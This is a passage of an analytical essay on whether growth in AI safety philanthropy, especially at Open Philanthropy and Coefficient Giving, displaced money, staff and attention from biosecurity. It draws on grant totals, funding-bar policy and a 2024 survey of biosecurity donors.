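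AI safety would probably lose more directly if donors from AI companies gave less. Suppose Coefficient Giving provides $1 billion a year for AI safety and $200 million for biosecurity, and donors from AI companies add $1 billion for AI safety and $50 million for biosecurity. If those donors then halve their giving, AI safety loses a quarter of its total and biosecurity loses a tenth. The ratio between the causes falls from 8 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1, even though both receive less money.

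Organisations that had expanded because they expected the new money would suffer most. Resolution, for example, began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and hoped to raise larger sums from a mix of donors once it had results. It could use the $108 million it had already secured to survive a fall, but it might have to give up further expansion. AI safety groups that lost other donors would turn to Coefficient Giving, as they did after FTX collapsed, which could raise the standard that biosecurity applicants had to meet.

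Coefficient Giving might also have less to spend. The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025. If it has risen as much as the founders' pledges did between March and November 2026, it would now be worth about $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's minimum forecast for all its AI grants in 2026. However, the gains might not all have gone to AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving promised a malaria charity future equity from its investments in both fields, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

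Coefficient Giving has already begun spending faster on other causes. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It had also halved its funding bar, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). The article attributes this mainly to expectations of AI wealth, which Coefficient Giving did not mention by name. If that wealth doesn't arrive, Coefficient Giving will have spent money in 2026 that it might otherwise have kept for later grants, including biosecurity grants.

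## Whether AI safety displaced biosecurity funding

In the years for which Coefficient Giving has published totals, its biosecurity grants did not fall as its AI grants rose, though they might have grown faster if nobody had worried about AI. There is better evidence that AI attracted people who could have started or run biosecurity projects, which is mostly what people mean when they say that AI has displaced biosecurity.

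### Who makes the claim

*AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* expressed a suspicion that too many people concerned with global catastrophic risks had moved to AI and that "too few are working on bio". It described AI as the new frontier, where the work carried more status and the experience helped a career. In autumn 2025 a recruitment notice, *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, described preventing biological catastrophe as neglected by the effective altruism community and "severely lacking in talent".

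Some of the funder's own staff agreed. Abbey, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that pays for training and recruitment, wrote in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* that biosecurity was probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin. Ajeya Cotra had already urged generalists to switch from AI to biosecurity. None of these writers claimed that anyone had diverted money from biosecurity.

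*The soul of EA is in trouble* makes a broader complaint about a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Biosecurity could lose from such a change, as could global health and animal welfare.

The claim can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity grants fell as AI grants rose | Yearly totals, counted in the same way, that move in opposite directions |
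| Biosecurity grants grew less than they would have | A fixed budget for both causes, or good biosecurity projects turned down because AI had used the money |
| Staff, founders and grantmakers' attention moved to AI | Career histories of people who left biosecurity for AI or chose between them; slower decisions on biosecurity grants |
| Biosecurity money went to AI-biology work | Biosecurity grants for testing AI models that replaced grants for masks, detectors or drugs |

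### A smaller share can be a larger sum

A fall in biosecurity's share of the money does not establish that AI safety displaced biosecurity funding, because the amount biosecurity receives can rise while its share falls. Suppose a funder has $100 million for the two causes and gives AI safety three times as much as biosecurity, which gets $25 million. Later the funder has $200 million and gives AI safety six times as much as biosecurity. Biosecurity's share falls from 25 to 14 per cent, but its funding rises to $28.6 million. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, the new split would have cut biosecurity's funding to $14.3 million. Under that split, the budget must reach $175 million for biosecurity to get as much as before.

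Whether biosecurity has lost money depends on why the budget grew. If the funder would have had $200 million anyway, biosecurity would have received $50 million under the old weights, so the new weights have cost it $21.4 million. If the extra $100 million arrived only because donors were alarmed about AI, biosecurity would otherwise still have $25 million, so it has gained $3.6 million.

Open Philanthropy's grants followed a similar course. Its AI grants averaged about $31 million a year up to 2021, and its biosecurity grants averaged about $24 million a year up to early 2024, or roughly 44 per cent of the two combined. By 2025 biosecurity's share had fallen to 16 per cent, but its funding had risen to $65 million, $41 million above its earlier average. If biosecurity had received 44 per cent of the 2025 total, it would have had about $181 million, $116 million more than it did.

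The periods don't match exactly, and the 2025 AI figure includes some grants that the earlier average leaves out. Better data would only slightly narrow the gap between those two answers, because they differ mainly in their assumptions about what Good Ventures would have done with its money if AI had not seemed urgent.

### Did biosecurity grants fall?

The claim that biosecurity grants fell has little support. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity total for 2024 was above its earlier average. It doubled in 2025 and more than doubled again in the first eight months of 2026, while AI grants were also growing very fast. Totals for 2022 and 2023 are missing, so a temporary fall in those years is possible.

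The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives most of its money to AI, but its biosecurity grants don't seem to have shrunk. A 2024 survey of biosecurity philanthropy estimated the fund's biosecurity giving at $1.7 million a year, and the fund's 2025 recommendations included $2.6 million for biosecurity. The two figures come from different analysts using different methods, so the increase may not be real.

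Biosecurity lost a major donor when fraud at FTX forced the Future Fund to close, which ended the fund's AI grants too. A chart of all longtermist giving might therefore show biosecurity funding falling just as ChatGPT drew attention to AI, but that drop would not be evidence that AI safety displaced biosecurity.

The Long-Term Future Fund is the clearest case of a general fund turning into an AI fund, though the sums are small. When its managers closed it in 2026, about $3.7 million remained. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they set aside roughly $0.9 million to start an AI fund under the same parent, EA Funds, and $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They expected most of the $2.8 million to go to AI as well.

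People with small projects could apply to the old fund at any time without an introduction. Its successor offers the same for AI. Biosecurity has thus lost one of the few funders that would consider a small, unusual application, but it cannot have lost much money. If a tenth of the fund's grants since 2017 had gone to biosecurity, that would have been about $400,000 a year. Coefficient Giving fills part of the gap by paying for individuals to move into biosecurity careers.

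The outgoing manager's main reasons for closing the fund were that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and that the grants he liked best were often legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The closure did not reflect a decision by the managers against biosecurity.

### A fixed budget or a common bar

AI safety could have received money that would otherwise have gone to biosecurity, even while biosecurity grants were growing. How likely this is depends on how the funder sets its budgets.

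Suppose a funder gives $75 million to AI safety and $25 million to biosecurity, and then $20 million of strong new AI safety projects appear. If its total budget is fixed at $100 million, it must cut its weakest $20 million of existing grants to fund them. If a quarter of those cuts are in biosecurity, biosecurity falls to $20 million and AI safety rises to $80 million. If the funder instead sets a fixed standard and funds every project that meets it, it spends $120 million. Biosecurity keeps its $25 million for now, but the funder has $20 million less for later years.

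In 2016 Open Philanthropy was close to judging grants against a fixed standard. Karnofsky thought it could afford every grant that met the standard, so a new AI grant did not need to replace another grant.

In January 2023, after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy ranked AI, biosecurity and community-building grants together and set a bar for funding that would lead to a reasonable rate of spending. Karnofsky cited the growth of AI alignment as one reason the bar had risen. This is the best evidence that AI could have displaced biosecurity grants, because more good AI projects raised the bar for all grants in the ranking. He also expected to end support for more grantees than usual.

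In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate how much good each grant did per dollar and fund everything better than the least valuable grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but did not trust the results enough to act on them. Even that method would not have protected biosecurity funding completely, because if strong AI projects were likely to appear later, the money for a weak biosecurity grant could do more good if saved for a few years.

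The new bar left some room for total spending to grow in 2023, though. A biosecurity project just below the bar might have missed out because of AI, but a strong one would still have been funded. Counting the projects that missed out would require the ranked list, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Several grantees offered to have their own rankings made public, but others thought readers would treat a rating of one grant as a judgment of the whole organisation.

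In November 2024, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that the organization had limited staff and knowledge, as well as limited funding, for risks from both AI and biology, and that it turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw. By 2026 nearly all its budgets were rising, so the two causes competed less for money. If AI did displace biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, it most likely happened in 2023 and 2024, when money was tighter and AI was expanding.

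### Was biosecurity short of money or projects?

A larger biosecurity budget would have helped only if there were good projects to spend it on. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that leading people in biosecurity said they had a clear plan and available funding, but too few entrepreneurial people who could take on and run a large project by themselves. The paper argues that biosecurity deserved more effort, so its author had no obvious reason to play down a shortage of money.

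The biosecurity team's behaviour fits that account. In autumn 2025 it was looking for new grantees as well as staff. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 2026, it asked for initial submissions of no more than 500 words and said that people with exciting ideas were often too slow to ask for money. A programme limited mainly by money would have less reason to make applying so easy, although any funder would like more good applications.

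Yet the team had ideas for spending far more money than it was. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the team's head, said in an August 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that philanthropists could stockpile 30 million reusable respirators for people who have to go out to work in a catastrophe, such as staff at power stations and water-treatment plants. At $10 each, the respirators would cost $300 million, more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave to biosecurity that year. If the price fell to $5, they would cost $150 million.

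A respirator of this kind lasts about 20 years, so at $10 it costs 50 cents per person for each year of protection. Snyder-Beattie considered that extremely good value, but his team was still in the early stages of thinking the project through. Someone would have to buy the masks, store them, and deliver them to the right homes when a pandemic began. An extra $300 million in 2025 therefore could not have protected anyone until there was an organisation to handle the logistics.

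So biosecurity had a greater shortage of organisations ready to spend money than of uses for it. But money can help create organisations by paying for recruitment and giving founders confidence that support will last. A larger biosecurity budget five years earlier might have produced more projects by 2025, so the shortage of founders doesn't rule out the possibility that AI safety funding held biosecurity back.

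### Where the people went

Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on ways to deal with the worst biological catastrophes. Some important projects had only a handful of full-time staff, and others had none. By early 2026, a single cohort at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, had about as many people as Snyder-Beattie's total.

If Open Philanthropy's $65 million for 2025 had all gone to those 100 people, each would have had at least $650,000 for salary and materials. Many biosecurity grants pay for laboratory work or for staff outside Snyder-Beattie's narrow count, so the real figure is lower. Still, a field with that much money per specialist seems more likely to be short of specialists than of money.

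AI safety did not necessarily draw the missing people away from biosecurity. Many of the researchers MATS trains know machine learning, and without AI safety they might have joined technology companies rather than biosecurity organisations. Biosecurity is more likely to have lost generalists, because a good manager or policy analyst could work in either field.

The clearest signs of a shift towards AI come from changes within organisations. Several groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported switched mainly or entirely to AI. One writer met more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, at two events on catastrophic risk in early 2024. He thought afterwards that AI safety had grown partly because newcomers had joined and partly because existing organisations had moved their effort. His example was the research group Rethink Priorities, which had started an AI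 policy think tank. Neither he nor the fund's analyst measured how much of this effort came from biosecurity rather than from global health or other subjects.

Someone working in biosecurity compared, in a comment, the number of people working on each problem with the size of its risk. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The commenter had heard that 4.5 times as many people worked on AI as on biosecurity, although Ord's estimate of the risk was only three times as high. If the same total number of people had been divided in proportion to the risks, biosecurity would have had about 38 per cent more of them. The comparison assumes that the two problems are equally tractable, and it doesn't show that AI caused the imbalance.

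The biosecurity field's own practices may have kept people away. A reader replied to *AIxBio looks pretty bad* that the field offered few routes into work on the worst threats, largely because its members feared spreading dangerous information. The reader also found the case for human extinction from biology less compelling than the case for extinction from AI, perhaps because biologists were unwilling to describe the threats in detail. The author agreed that this caution had "smothered a lot of talent development". The author thought higher pay and the excitement of AI also mattered, including in their own choices, but concluded that the biggest cause was probably that biosecurity was weak at training people and publicising its work.

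Funders' choices partly caused that weakness. Abbey credited much of the progress in AI safety to training programmes, but could name only one devoted entirely to biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Existing programmes had only recently begun to add biosecurity places. If AI displaced biosecurity anywhere in Coefficient Giving's budget, a likely place is the $400 million Opportunities fund, where AI and biosecurity training programmes could have competed directly without the result showing in either cause's total.

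It is harder to tell whether grantmakers neglected biosecurity. From 2016, Karnofsky spent much of his time on AI, but the biosecurity programme had its own specialist. A record of how long applicants in each field waited for a decision would help settle the question, but Coefficient Giving has not published one.

### Money for AI-biology work

Open Philanthropy's grant labels until 2025 suggest that AI money was supporting the study of a biological risk, rather than biosecurity money moving from physical defences to tests of AI models. Open Philanthropy paid for SecureBio's work on AI models under its AI heading. AI companies also pay for some of this work. SecureBio typically charges a company for evaluating its models, and OpenAI paid for the evaluation of GPT-5.5.

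The 2024 survey found little work on biological risks from AI that effective altruist donors had not funded. Its rough guess was that such work received between $1 million and $10 million a year, and quite possibly less, from the biosecurity money it had counted. It also noted that people usually counted such work as AI safety, which it did not cover.

In 2026, by contrast, the biosecurity team made technical safeguards one of its four priorities and asked for tests of AI models under that heading. It has not said how much it spent on them. It awarded at least $150 million in about eight months, so the rest of biosecurity would have received less than in all of 2025 only if AI-biology work received more than $85 million, or 57 per cent, of that total. That seems unlikely, since respirators and clean air were also priorities.

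The 2026 call no longer included some kinds of biosecurity work, such as pathogen detection and far-UVC light. The money for these areas is as likely to have gone to respirators and air filters as to AI tests.

People seem to have shifted more than grants have. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* says that most of the few people working on the worst biological threats were trying to control access to dangerous materials or to evaluate AI models. It argues that access controls will probably fail and that, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a freely available model, evaluations will mostly be useful for alarming politicians. It calls for more people to work on physical defences, which would help whatever the source of the outbreak. Abbey found the same imbalance in training, where a handful of programmes taught AI-biology but there was little material on respirators, clean buildings, detection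 or new drugs.

### The money AI brought to biosecurity

Coefficient Giving's staff gave AI as a reason to spend more on biosecurity. In the 2026 call, they described how AI could help an attacker and said the team was "looking to spend more and spend faster as a result". Coefficient Giving had opened its appeal for AI safety donors the previous October with AI's skill at virology, so it was using the same danger to raise money for both causes.

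Snyder-Beattie wanted to put the four-part plan for physical and medical defences in place within about two and a half years. When Wiblin asked whether progress in AI had set that deadline, he answered "possibly". He believed the work could be done in that time and saw no reason to be less ambitious, but added that even a 10 per cent chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint. Much of the plan would have been worth doing even without advances in AI.

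AI may also have helped biosecurity by making Coefficient Giving and its donors richer. The funder was increasing its support for global health at the same time, which suggests that fear of AI-designed pathogens was not the only reason biosecurity funding grew in 2026. Either way, biosecurity probably would not have received $150 million that year if AI had made no progress since 2021.

Private investors were also putting money into biosecurity. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* lists three companies that had recently raised money. Valthos raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against bioterrorism threats, raised $15 million, and Aclid, which builds systems for screening DNA orders, raised $4 million. The $49 million total is about three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy gave to biosecurity in 2025.

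The essay endorsed such companies without reservation but identified no likely buyers for their products. Governments would be the usual customers, but the proposed US budget for 2026 included a $361 million cut to BARDA, the agency that helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. Although most of BARDA's work concerns more ordinary threats than the ones Snyder-Beattie plans for, the proposed cut was more than five times Open Philanthropy's biosecurity total for 2025. Federal budget cuts were therefore a greater threat to biosecurity companies' income than AI safety grants were.

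### How dependent biosecurity is on one funder

If Open Philanthropy did hold back biosecurity grants because of AI, the harm would depend on whether other funders could make up the difference. The 2024 survey of biosecurity philanthropy is the main attempt to identify the other funders.

The survey drew its list of more than 100 foundations from the first five to ten pages of results for web searches that combined terms such as "far-UVC" or "lab leaks" with "foundation" or "grant". It estimated the least and the most that each foundation might plausibly spend on biosecurity in a year, usually from the foundation's annual reports, and in most cases took the midpoint. The low estimates added up to about $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion.

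As a check, he used five methods to estimate how much philanthropists give to public health, assumed that 1 per cent of it goes to biosecurity, and arrived at no more than about $1.3 billion. He settled on roughly $1 billion a year, and was about 70 per cent confident that the true figure lay between $500 million and $2 billion. Much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about what counts as biosecurity, such as whether a grant for flu vaccines qualifies. He thought this disagreement could make his figures wrong by a factor of five.

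Readers found two mistakes after publication. To estimate how much went to each type of work, the author had assumed that a foundation divided its money equally among its main interests. He forgot to do the division, so he counted the money of a foundation with five interests five times. Correcting this changed the breakdown somewhat but not the $1 billion figure.

The author's other mistake was to treat $88 billion as the American government's yearly spending on biosecurity, when it was a funding request covering five years. He replaced it with $24.3 billion for 2023. He had concluded from the wrong figure that the United States supplied about 90 per cent of government money for biosecurity, and that changing American policy was the clearest way to get more. He removed that advice and became much less confident of it.

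Effective altruist donors supplied about 4 per cent of the $1 billion. The claim that they supply more than 80 per cent of philanthropic money for catastrophic biological risk is less certain. A reader suggested it after dividing the author's figure of 4 per cent by 5 per cent, his guess at the largest share of the total that went to extreme risks. The author agreed that the result seemed right, but he had calculated spending on extreme risks by adding up the effective altruist donors' grants, so the two figures are not independent. If the true share for extreme risks were 8 per cent, the movement would supply only half of it.

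The author had other reasons to believe the higher figure. For example, he had looked for projects on detecting extreme pandemics early and found none outside the movement that described themselves that way. The 80 per cent applies only to philanthropy, since he thought governments, especially the American one, probably paid for most work on extreme biological risks.

Four effective altruist donors each gave at least $1 million a year: Open Philanthropy ($30 million), Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors ($10 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.7 million) and Founders Pledge ($1 million). If they provide 80 per cent of philanthropic money for extreme biological risk, the total is about $53 million, and Open Philanthropy provides 56 per cent of it. Cutting its biosecurity grants by a fifth, or $6 million, would then reduce philanthropic funding for extreme biological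 risk by 11 per cent, but biosecurity philanthropy as a whole by only about half a per cent.

Biosecurity had so few other funders that Open Philanthropy's funding bar was in practice close to the bar for the entire field. Competition from AI safety could therefore have harmed biosecurity considerably by raising that bar slightly, even though total biosecurity funding kept growing.

One reader of the survey questioned why Open Philanthropy had commissioned it so late. The reader argued that knowing how much others spend helps a funder choose a new cause, but that a funder that had already given so much to biosecurity should be measuring what its next grant would achieve. The survey cannot be used to measure that, and its author warned against treating a small budget as proof of neglect. Work on vaccines or antibiotic resistance might also help against an engineered pathogen, and many people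 in biosecurity could apply to the foundations that fund such work.

### The complaint that Open Philanthropy gave too much

A 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* made the reverse complaint, that Open Philanthropy's money could crowd out other priorities in biosecurity. A large donor with a strong interest in extreme pandemics gives researchers a reason to study them instead of natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents.

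Open Philanthropy was too small to displace biosecurity funding across the whole field. Its $30 million a year was about 3 per cent of biosecurity philanthropy in the 2024 survey and about 0.1 per cent of what the American government spent. Zabel's 2017 case for biosecurity offers a possible reply to this argument about size, since she thought researchers had avoided the worst cases partly because money for them was scarce.

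Open Philanthropy could have a large effect on a single institute, and its grants to the Johns Hopkins centre were partly meant to change the centre's priorities. The centre still worked on natural disease afterwards, for example in its coronavirus exercise, Event 201. Finding out whether it dropped anything useful would require comparing its projects before and after the grants.

After the article appeared, a biosecurity researcher on an Open Philanthropy scholarship raised the concern again, complaining that the funder controlled nearly all the effective altruism movement's efforts to recruit people into the field and that its staff were unusually cautious about discussing threats. Newcomers therefore tended to fixate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. Other biosecurity experts had also begun to grow suspicious of advocates who could not explain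 their reasoning.

The head of Effective Giving's biosecurity programme replied that grantmakers kept quiet partly because of concerns about dangerous information, but also because writing takes time and they worried about relations with donors. He thought the last two obstacles would be easier to remove.
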